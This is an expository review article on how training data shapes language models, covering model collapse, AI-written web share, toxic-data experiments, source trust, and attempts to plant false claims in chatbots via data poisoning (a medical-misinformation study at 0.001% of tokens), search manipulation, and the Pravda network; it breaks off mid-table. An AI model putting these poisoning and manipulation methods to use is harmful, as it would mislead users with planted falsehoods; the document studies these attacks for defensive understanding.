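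When each round's machine-written text replaced the old data, the models got steadily worse at predicting real TinyStories text. By the eighth round, the largest one was producing phrases like "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the researchers kept the old data, the error stayed level or fell at every model size tested. Part of the difference could have come from the growing amount of training data, so they also tested a version in which each round's training set was entirely machine-written but as large as the accumulated one. Those models still got worse, but more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment tests the value of keeping the original data rather than the value of human writing.

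Keeping the old data worked less well in a test with image models trained on 200,000 photographs of faces. The error still rose, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old. The generated faces still varied in major ways such as gender but seemed to lose details such as glasses.

### Why keeping the old data limits the error

The mathematics is easiest to follow in linear regression, where a model fits a weighted sum of *d* inputs to *T* noisy measurements. If the noise has variance σ², the first model's expected error is

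*E*<sub>1</sub> = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1).

That model then generates *T* new measurements with fresh noise of the same size, and the cycle repeats. Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved that if each batch replaces the last, every round adds another *E*<sub>1</sub>, so the error after *n* rounds is *nE*<sub>1</sub>.

If the batches accumulate, the newest one is only 1/*n* of the data in round *n*, and its noise moves the fit by only 1/*n* as much. Error here is a squared distance, so the round adds *E*<sub>1</sub>/*n*². Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that the total is

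*E*<sub>1</sub>(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) ≤ *E*<sub>1</sub> × π²/6 ≈ 1.645*E*<sub>1</sub>.

With ever-larger collections of purely machine-written data, the error falls in between. Round *n* adds *E*<sub>1</sub>/*n*, so the total grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of *n*. The table gives the error as a multiple of *E*<sub>1</sub>.

| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace it with a larger collection each time | Keep everything |
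|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

By round 100, the real measurements make up just 1% of the accumulated data, yet the error is less than double its initial value. This counts against a simple reading of the premise that what a model learns depends on the relative amounts of good and bad text. A small share of good data is enough here because the other 99% is derived from it, and the random errors added in each round partly cancel.

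Systematic errors don't cancel. Suppose every model in the chain also makes the same small mistake, *b*, in the data it generates. With accumulation, round *n* shifts the fit by a further *b*/*n*, always in the same direction. The total shift is about 1.9*b* after 10 rounds and 4.2*b* after 100, and it grows without limit. Keeping the original data slows this drift a lot but doesn't stop it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work by Barzilai and Shamir showing another limit, that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

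### How much fresh text is enough

Researchers disagree about how much real data a chain of models needs. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, holds that even 1% makes a qualitative difference. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports evidence that small fixed shares are not enough, and argues that more human data is needed than earlier work implied. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) finds that collapse typically appears within a few generations when each round has too little fresh real data.

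Much of the disagreement may be over what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for error that keeps growing without limit, while others use it for any serious loss of quality. The regression example can show how far apart these are. Suppose each round uses *T* measurements, of which a share α is new and real and the rest comes from the previous model. A mistake in the previous model then carries over at 1 − α of its size, and the error settles at about

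*E*<sub>1</sub> / (1 − (1 − α)²).

Even 1% fresh data stops the error from growing indefinitely, but the error levels off at about 50 times *E*<sub>1</sub>, which is far too high for a good model. With 10% fresh data it levels off at 5.3 times *E*<sub>1</sub>, with 50% at 1.33 times, and with 90% at 1.01 times. The 90% figure fits an experiment in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), where the output of a diffusion model, a type mostly used to generate images, remained stable when 90% of each round's data was fresh.

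A limit on the error also doesn't make machine-written text as good as real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites earlier findings that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained only on real data, even though the chain of models never collapses.

### How much of the web is machine-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2019 and August 2026. They ran the text through automatic detectors and adjusted the results for the detectors' known error rates. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

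Other estimates are lower. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found clear signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. They used one of the same detectors but did not adjust for pages it missed or flagged wrongly. The two studies also selected pages differently, which may explain part of the gap.

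Under the higher estimate, 76% of each round's data is fresh, and the regression formula gives an error only about 6% above *E*<sub>1</sub>. This calculation is crude. It counts pages rather than tokens, treats pages that a model only edited as pure model output, and assumes that all errors are random. It also ignores that people choose which output to publish, which probably removes some of the worst. Still, it suggests that random errors passed from model to model are a small problem at today's share of machine-written pages. If that share kept growing at its recent pace, it would reach half of all pages in late 2029, and the formula would then give an error 33% above *E*<sub>1</sub>.

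The web is also closer to the case where data accumulates than to the case where new data replaces old. Old pages stay online or remain in Common Crawl's archive after they disappear. Developers can still train on text from before 2022, when hardly any of the web was machine-written, and Olmo 3's 104 snapshots include a good deal of it. They have no such reserve for later events. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of English-language pages published since ChatGPT's release. Graphite, a search marketing firm, estimates that AI generated most of the text in 49.9% of new English articles in early 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. A model's knowledge of a recent event or a new drug may therefore depend much more on text from earlier models than its knowledge of the French Revolution does.

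Human authors can do the most good on those newer subjects if they write from their own knowledge. A first-hand report of a council meeting adds information that no earlier model had, while a chatbot's summary of what is already online mostly adds another noisy copy.

Machine-written text is also concentrated on poorly connected sites. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages from the sites with the fewest important links to them, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, compared with 11.6% of pages from the best-connected sites. The two least-connected groups accounted for 79% of the growth since 2021. A developer could reduce the machine-written share by favouring well-connected sites, but would lose the writing of many people who know about small places and unusual subjects. Quality filters may increase the machine-written share. Olmo 3's classifier had chatbot conversations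 among its good examples, so it may well give high scores to pages that a chatbot wrote.

Machine-written text isn't always bad, and the Olmo 3 team deliberately used a lot of it in midtraining. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) cites some experiments in which a small proportion of synthetic data did significant harm, and others in which synthetic data helped when researchers used it carefully.

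### When some bad text helps

Removing toxic language (insults, slurs and other abuse) from a corpus doesn't always make a better model. This is an exception to the assumption so far that less bad text is better. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on a filtered web corpus plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abusive posts. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mix.

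Before any later adjustment, the average toxicity of the model's output on one set of prompts rose with 10% 4chan text, as one would expect, from 41.4 to 49.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. The average penalty on ordinary web text hardly changed, rising from 2.60 to 2.62, or about 2% in perplexity.

The order reversed once the researchers tried to make the models less toxic. One method was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from patterns associated with toxicity as the model generates text. They also tried two common kinds of post-training, supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of answers.

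| Method | Toxicity, clean data only | Toxicity, with 10% 4chan | Penalty on ordinary text, clean data only | Penalty on ordinary text, with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
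| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The strong-steering row is the least useful, though its results look the most impressive, because strong steering raised the perplexity of the model trained with 4chan data by 84%. Weak steering is a better test. It left that model much less toxic than medium steering left the clean one, and did less damage to ordinary performance. DPO also showed a solid benefit, but the gain from supervised fine-tuning was small.

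Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic text forms a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which later training can suppress without disturbing much else. They found that simple classifiers could detect toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan data than from that of a model trained without it. In a toy experiment with artificial sequences, they also found that the representation of an underrepresented pattern overlapped less with those of other patterns as its share of the data grew.

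Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% 4chan data and rose again with more, although it stayed below the clean model's level. The researchers call 10% a sweet spot for their small models and advise developers to find their own figure by experiment. They also tested the models with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. With strong steering, these prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model with 4chan data and 46% of the time against the clean one. The difference is 15 prompts out of 200, which could be due to chance.

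The result probably doesn't extend to false claims. Abuse is usually recognisable from its wording, so a model can learn to recognise it and a developer can then reduce it in the model's output. A page that falsely describes Dorvane as safe with alcohol may read exactly like an accurate page about another drug. Unless something else marks it as false, extra copies would teach the model the claim but not that it is false.

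## Disputed claims: number, consistency and source

The premise that learning depends on the relative amounts of good and bad text roughly implies that a model will favor whichever version of a disputed claim appears on more pages. This is hard to check on the real web, where nobody has counted the pages on each side of most disputes, so researchers write their own corpora and decide how often each version of a claim appears. Their experiments suggest that numbers matter a great deal when the false pages agree with one another, and much less when they don't. The style of a page and the record of its source also make some difference.

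### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems with worked solutions. The main corpus contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random, so one solution might simplify 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 11 and the next might contain an unrelated error. In another version, the wrong solutions to all problems of the same type followed the same false rule, for example that *a*(*b* + *c*) equals *ab* + *c*.

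The usual way to test such a model is to compare the probability it gives the correct solution with the probability it gives one wrong solution. This overstates the model's preference for truth whenever errors can take several forms. Say a problem has ten possible wrong answers, and the model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct. It gives 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each wrong one. The correct answer is more probable in every comparison, but the model is as likely to produce a wrong answer as the right one.

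To avoid this, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have written for a problem and added up their probabilities:

share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + *P*(false<sub>1</sub>) + … + *P*(false<sub>*N*</sub>)).

A model that matches frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many wrong solutions there are. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against random errors was 59.0%, and 59.4% on a second corpus with a different problem generator. When the comparison included only the one error that the corpus contained, the share rose to 77.6%. By the simplest measure, the models ranked the correct solution above that error in 87.4% of pairs. The models therefore do favor correct solutions, but their margin above 50% is only a quarter to a third as large as the pairwise tests suggest.

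Smaller models showed no preference on the main corpus, but that result is hard to interpret because the measure is biased downwards for them. In a related test, the smallest model scored 64.1% even though its corpus contained no errors and the ideal score was 100%.

The models showed no preference for the truth over a coherent false rule at any size. The truth's share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, and moved closer to 50% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. Results were similar for the Wikipedia paragraphs that consistently moved events from Paris to Tokyo, where models favoured the original in 46% to 49% of pairs. The exception was a false rule that added a fixed number to the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. The truth's share against that rule was 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so it remains unclear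 which features of a false rule keep models from favouring the truth.

The difference also appeared in the answers the models wrote. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, compared with 35.5% for models trained with coherent errors.

### When one side has the majority

Random errors have less influence than their frequency would predict, even when they outnumber correct solutions. With four wrong solutions for every correct one, a model that matched frequencies would give correct solutions a 20% share, but the 86-million-parameter models gave them 36%.

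Once a coherent error has a majority in the training data, models' preference for it rises quickly as its share grows. When the false rule accounted for 60% of solutions in the corpus, the smallest models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs. This rose to 85% when the rule accounted for 70% of solutions, and to 90% at 80%. Pairwise comparison is fair here because each problem has only one wrong answer.

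These percentages measure how often the models preferred the false answer, not how much probability they gave it. A model that gave the false answer a 60% probability on every problem would prefer it in 100% of pairs, so the 72% doesn't mean that the models gave the false answer a higher probability than its share of the corpus. The preference still matters to users, because a model that always outputs its most probable answer can give the false one nearly every time, even if that answer has only a small majority in the corpus.

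Some errors fall between purely random ones and a single false rule. They take many forms but depend on something in the model's input. In one experiment, the wrong solution to a multiplication was off by one of ten fixed amounts, determined by the last digit of a number in the problem. Krestnikov scored models trained on these errors and models trained on random errors against the same list of about 17 possible wrong solutions per problem. The table shows the truth's share, where 50% again means no preference.

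| Errors in the corpus | 418 million parameters | 1.12 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 55.5% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Determined by a visible digit | 44.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| None | 97.9% | 98.1% | 99.0% |

Errors that the model can learn to predict do better than errors it can't, and this pattern holds across a sevenfold range of model sizes. The models that scored below 50% may have been less sure of the right answer without adopting the false system. At 474 million parameters, the correct solution still had 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong solution that the corpus used.

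In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov explained the preference for truth by compression. A correct system of rules has a shorter description than a set of unrelated errors, and training favors short descriptions. The title still reflects that idea, but Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that models filter out a false system more strongly the longer its description is. Much of the evidence came from models trained with two competing false rules, which preferred the truth in 79% of pairs, compared with 47% for models trained with one. The truth's share of the total probability was about 48% in both cases, so the increase came from dividing the wrong answers' probability between two rules. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that the truth does worse than chance against a coherent rule and that a preference for truth appears at every model size.

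All of these models are tiny by current standards, and most of them saw nothing but mathematics. Krestnikov makes no claims about production models.

### How many true pages would restore the balance

The volunteers might face a larger corpus in which 1,000 pages consistently call Dorvane safe with alcohol and 500 carry the warning. If the model matches frequencies, the outcome depends entirely on which pages the volunteers add.

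| Pages added | Pages with the warning | False pages | Probability of the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |
| 500 with the warning | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1,000 with the warning | 1,500 | 1,000 | 60% |
| A million good pages on other subjects | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |

Each further gain requires more new warnings than the last. Raising the probability to 80% would take 3,500, and raising it to 90% would take 8,500. A careful article has an estimated chance of roughly 17% of reaching the corpus, so getting 500 more warnings in would mean writing about 2,900.

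Uncoordinated authors who make different mistakes are easier to outweigh than a smaller group that repeats one false claim. If the false pages were split among ten incompatible errors, with 100 pages for each, the original 500 warnings would already be the most common answer, five times as common as any other.

This example is only an illustration, since production models also use other cues, and related text may help more than the last row implies. When Krestnikov added correct problems from other domains to a corpus with false rules, so that they made up a quarter of it, the smallest models preferred correct derivatives in 56% of pairs, up from 35%. The benefit shrank when the added problems made up half the corpus. In another test, the tasks included checks that depended on other areas of mathematics. The smallest models then preferred the truth in 71% of pairs instead of 47%, and the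 86-million-parameter models in 61% instead of 51%. Krestnikov measured these effects only with pairwise comparisons, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The results do suggest that a page explaining how Dorvane and alcohol damage the liver could help more than one that just repeats the warning.

### Style and reputation

Formal writing has an advantage over casual writing when claims conflict. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of facts, covering date and place of birth, university, subject and employer. For each person, five short biographies presented one set in one style, and five presented the other set in a different style. The researchers further trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model on these biographies, then measured which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability.

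The model preferred the newspaper version to the one in the style of a novel 63.9% of the time, and to the social media version 60.7% of the time. Scientific reports did about as well as newspapers. The model preferred correctly spelled biographies to misspelled ones 59.5% of the time. Results varied a lot by type of fact. The model preferred the newspaper version to the novel version in 80.1% of cases for birth dates, but only 55.0% for employers. It preferred the newspaper version even when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so it wasn't just matching their style.

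Three other models of about the same size, two of them Chinese, also preferred newspapers to social media, by margins of 57.2% to 77.3%. Within one family of models, larger models had a stronger preference.

Li and colleagues suggest that style affects which claims a model adopts because the model learns which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they put the names of invented newspapers at the start of biographies and divided the newspapers into two groups. For some people, additional biographies with no named source mostly supported one group. For others, each group made a single claim and no other text supported either. In those cases, the model preferred the claim from the group that had agreed with the majority about other people, and did so more often when that majority had been larger. It could distinguish the groups even when every claim came from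 the same newspaper and they differed only in whether the issue number was above or below 1,000.

The preference for newspapers disappeared when the researchers made other biographies agree equally often with the newspaper and novel versions, and it reversed when those biographies agreed with the novels nine times out of ten.

A well-written page from a careful author therefore probably influences a model more than a sloppy forum post does. But falsehoods written in the same style get the same advantage, and an attacker can easily produce formal prose with a language model. Li and colleagues trained existing models on synthetic biographies, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a full pretraining run.

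Models can also learn to trust a source and apply that trust to new claims. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases. The training data included statements of who each alias was, each beginning with one of two random strings that stood for a source. Questions and answers elsewhere in the data were always consistent with the statements from one source and never with those from the other. For instance, if the reliable source said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, another text would say that xyz had been a queen.

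Next, they trained the model on statements about new aliases, with no questions or answers to show which were correct. The model later answered questions about these aliases better when the reliable source had introduced them. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. It first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with model size.

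A source's general reliability could also lead a model to learn its false statements. When each source kept to its usual behaviour for 95% of the people, the model absorbed the reliable source's false statements more than the unreliable source's true ones. By the same logic, one false entry in an otherwise dependable reference work could do more harm than the same entry on a site full of errors.

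The effect is fragile. On direct questions about who an alias was, it vanished if the original statement put the famous name before the alias. In one test, the model also learned more from a source it had never seen before than from the reliable one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues cannot explain why.

### How often a fact has to appear

Comparing the number of true and false pages doesn't show whether the model will retain the claims in either. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining two earlier OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters, and inserted passages about invented subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once. Others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or reworded each time.

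Every encounter raised the probability the model gave to the facts in the passage, and the gain then faded as training continued on other text. The loss was fast at first and slower later. Over any stretch in which the time since the last encounter grew by a given factor, say from 100 steps to 1,000, the model lost roughly the same fraction of its original gain:

loss ≈ *a* log(*t*<sub>2</sub>/*t*<sub>1</sub>),

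where *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub> are the times at the start and end of the stretch and *a* measures how quickly the model forgets.

If a fact reappears in training before the model loses the gain from its last appearance, the gains build up until the model can state the fact. With longer gaps, further training doesn't help. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap that still allows learning the learnability threshold. They estimated it by extending the fitted curves and expect it to vary between kinds of fact, so it doesn't give a fixed number of pages per fact.

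The model initially learned more from exact copies than from paraphrases, but it forgot them faster, and the two were about equal by the end of the experiment. A contributor therefore loses little by rewording a warning, and rewording also protects it from deduplication. The larger model learned more than the smaller one each time it saw a fact. More pretraining beforehand did not make a model learn new facts faster.

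Forgetting complicates the last row of the Dorvane table. A million unrelated pages don't change the ratio of true to false pages, but they lengthen the gaps between pages about the drug. If there are few enough pages on each side, the model might retain neither version. Dilution could then weaken a rare falsehood, but it would also weaken the rare truth. Forgetting also means that pages near the end of training should have more influence than the same pages near the beginning.

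Experiments on how much a model can store support the same conclusion. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on synthetic biographies and estimated how much information the models retained. They stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, usually in varied wording, and about one bit when each fact appeared 100 times.

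They then mixed in "junk", which took up seven-eighths of the training tokens. With 100 appearances per useful fact, the models' capacity for useful facts fell to a twentieth of its level without junk. With 1,000 appearances, it was still a little below that level. The junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, so many that most never came up during training and few came up twice. It contained no lies. When the junk was instead about the same 1,000 people over and over, it did no harm.

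The damage thus came from many facts that each appeared too rarely for the model to learn. A million excellent pages of obscure history could have a similar effect on a model with too little capacity. It is uncertain how far this applies to much larger models.

Labelling the useful data reduced the damage. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker at the start of every useful biography, without explaining it to the models, the loss at 100 appearances shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of two. At 300 appearances, the models stored as much as they had at 100 without any junk. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend that developers put the domain name, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of every page, so that a model can learn which sites are useful. However, their marker separated learnable facts from one-off ones, not true claims from false ones.

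An outside author cannot control such labels but can name a source in the text, and it seems best to do so early. In the newspaper experiment, the model developed distinct internal representations for the two groups of newspapers only when their names came before the biographies. A model processes text in order, so a source named after a claim cannot affect how the model processes that claim.

### Medical misinformation at one token in 100,000

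Bad data can do harm even when it makes up a tiny share of a corpus. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text. They replaced only 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. These models still matched clean models on the standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

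This is consistent with the idea that the majority wins, because nearly all of the untouched text had nothing to do with the claims under attack. As with Dorvane, the misinformation would have made up a far larger share of the text about a particular treatment than of the whole corpus. Specific drugs are particularly exposed. Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile and found that medication names were among the rarest, while terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common.

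A tiny percentage can also be a lot of text. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 0.001% is about 59 million tokens, or some 40,000 essays of 1,500 tokens each. Graf and colleagues used the same percentage as the lowest dose in their experiment with one-sided brand claims.

As a defence, Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs, diseases and side effects, and flagging any answer that claims a relationship missing from the graph. The method caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that figure with the proportion of flagged content that is harmful, was 85.7%, so about one in five flags was a false alarm.

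With this method, good contributions don't have to outnumber false ones, because one correct entry in the graph can block a false answer however many web pages support it. The falsehood remains in the model, though, and the method only works where experts have built a reliable graph and keep it up to date. A new drug or a recently discovered side effect might be missing from the graph, and most political or historical disputes have no comparable database.

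### What is true and what sounds true

A model may also judge claims by how plausible they sound, which would put surprising truths at a disadvantage. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, using copies of Olmo 3 7B and 32B saved at many points during pretraining. These models are much larger than Krestnikov's. Each prompt began with labelled claims that were obviously true or false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris (true) or that the Renaissance began in Japan (false). The model then had to label either a true claim that sounds false, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, or a common misconception that sounds true.

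The scores repeatedly jumped up and down between saved copies of the model rather than rising steadily, as they would if models gradually became better at telling truth from plausibility. Scores on ten common datasets were stable over the same period, so the jumps don't reflect a general change in ability. The 32-billion-parameter model did better across the researchers' tests, but its behaviour also switched back and forth on the harder ones.

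The jumps can be extreme. In one of the other tests, the prompt gave example sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3, then asked for a sum whose answer didn't continue the pattern. The larger model got 81% of these final sums right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

Wen and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. A single additional training step barely changed the behaviour, and averaging five saved copies reduced the jumps without removing them. They think that general methods and shallow shortcuts compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training may determine which prevails. If so, the order of the training data can affect how a model judges a claim, even when the numbers of true and false pages stay the same.

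Every labelled example in the truth test was obviously true or obviously false, so a model that labelled claims by how they sound would have fitted the examples perfectly. The test shows whether a model goes by truth or by sound when both rules fit, and a model that fails it may still have learned the right fact about Mercury. The researchers also didn't count how often the corpus stated each misconception, so the results can't show how many accurate pages it takes to overcome one.

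## Mass publishing campaigns and topics with little coverage

Outside experiments, the sides of a dispute don't necessarily have the same number of pages, and many subjects have hardly any. A data void is a topic on which little reliable text exists. The term comes from research by Golebiewski and boyd on search engines, and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) applies it to chatbots.

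When little has been written about a topic, a few accurate or false pages can decide the answer. Suppose 1,500 pages discuss the drug Dorvane and 1,000 of them are wrong. Ten more accurate pages would raise the accurate share from 33.3% to 33.8%. If the only existing pages were two false ones, the same ten would raise it from zero to 83%. Likewise, if the only existing pages were two accurate ones, ten false pages would lower it from 100% to 17%.

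### Training and search

A web page can influence a chatbot's answer through training or through search. Training on the page changes the model's parameters. With search, the chatbot looks for pages relevant to a user's question, copies text from some of the results into its prompt and writes an answer based on that text, without any change to the parameters.

Topics with little coverage matter more for search than for training. A chatbot that searches the web needs to read a page only once, and the page competes with only a few other results. In training, Chang and colleagues found, a model tends to forget a fact that appears only a few times. Ten pages on an obscure subject could therefore determine what a chatbot tells users when it searches, yet have no lasting effect on a model trained on them. Pages also reach chatbots faster through search, but the resulting mistakes are easier to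 fix because a developer can block a site without retraining the model.

In early 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page for his own website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours Google's AI tools and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat it. Some answers mentioned that the page might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it wasn't satire, which seemed to help for a while.

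The page reached the chatbots through search, not training. A day is far too short for a developer to collect a page, train a model on it and release the result. Landymore, in *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People*, also reports that the trick exploits the way chatbots search for answers missing from their training data. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) nevertheless presented the episode as proof that anyone with a website can poison training data.

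A second reporter, Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider*, then published a rival page that named her champion, but it failed. Germain thinks search engines ranked his page higher because more people had written about it by then. He had written about it himself in a BBC article, which explained that the contest was fake.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes on a much larger scale. It collects material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing its own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counts nearly 300 active sites in the network. It reports in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) that these sites published 6.3 million articles in 2025, repeating 115 false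 claims.

The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, warned in early 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming". One of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder, which is consistent with that warning. Ridl reports that the sites are heavily optimised for search engines, and that the French agency Viginum documented that links to them were being systematically inserted into Wikipedia articles.

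In April 2026, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab looked for the network's text in Common Crawl. The lab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reports about 40,000 archived pages from the English-language site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. That equals 0.002% of one monthly release, which has about 2 billion pages.

Far fewer would end up in a finished corpus. If Olmo 3's rules and example weighting scheme treated them like average pages, about 3,700 would be left, and deduplication would probably remove more. Spread evenly over the 115 false claims, 3,700 pages would be about 32 per claim. That would be negligible for a topic as widely covered as the general course of the war, but it could be all the text there is on a claim that nobody else has written about. Even then, 32 pages might be too few for the model to remember.

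DFRLab also tested whether propaganda had reached the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which had only been through pretraining. The researchers entered the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model continued with the rest. The model reproduced a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model also completed a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster.

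The test couldn't cover the Pravda network, because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the researchers couldn't get the model to reproduce any of its text. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, used scripts to load the text of many of its pages, so Common Crawl saved those pages without their text. It did capture the text of paid press releases on the same sites, which loaded without scripts.

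DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", which is a fair reading for the RT article. But a model that can finish an article from its first sentence won't necessarily repeat the article's claims when a user asks about them. DFRLab also cites the finding that 250 documents are enough to compromise a model, but those documents installed a backdoor with its own trigger, whereas a false claim about Ukraine has to compete with everything else in the corpus about Ukraine.

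There is better evidence from China that state media can influence a model through training. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, covers a paper in *Nature* on how state control of the media affects what models write. In one experiment, shown in *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, researchers gave copies of Llama 2 additional pretraining, some on state media and others on ordinary web text, and compared how often each copy's answers were more favourable than the original model's. The researchers concluded that state-controlled media in training data influences how models discuss politics. However, additional training only on state media is much heavier exposure than a few thousand pages in a corpus of billions. A government that controls most of the news in a language can supply that much text,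 but the Pravda network's share of English is tiny.

### Why the audits disagree

Most measurements of the network's success involve chatbots that can search the web. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that 33% of the answers repeated them. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts or its scoring rules. They also say it used obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and counted some answers as repeating a false claim even though they flagged it as disinformation.

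They ran their own test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on a single day in April 2025. Of their 13 prompts, five came from NewsGuard, three covered well-known claims that reputable outlets had debunked, and five closely followed very specific stories on Pravda sites. They entered each prompt into each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim.

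All 34 citations came from NewsGuard's prompts or the very specific ones, and none from the three well-known claims. If mass publishing had given the network a general influence over chatbots, they should have cited its sites on the well-known subjects too. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the citations to data voids rather than manipulation.

The study is small, and nearly all of the citations came from Copilot. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so the other 17 false answers must have had other origins, possibly including training. The two explanations are more compatible than the study's title implies. A void explains why a chatbot finds no better source, but somebody still has to publish the false page it finds. Alyukov and colleagues note that the network republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, which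 suggests that it isn't targeting voids. It may not need to, since a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some voids by accident.

Two studies from late 2026 support the idea that coverage makes the difference. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes by far the largest audit, with 6,000 questions, five models and nearly 90,000 answers. Software generated the questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. Fewer than 10% of answers to the propaganda-based questions agreed with the Kremlin's narrative, and the rate was lower for questions based on ordinary news.

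GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested language models on topics chosen because Kremlin-aligned sites promote them and mainstream outlets barely cover them. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%.

| Audit | Questions about | Answers | Share that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
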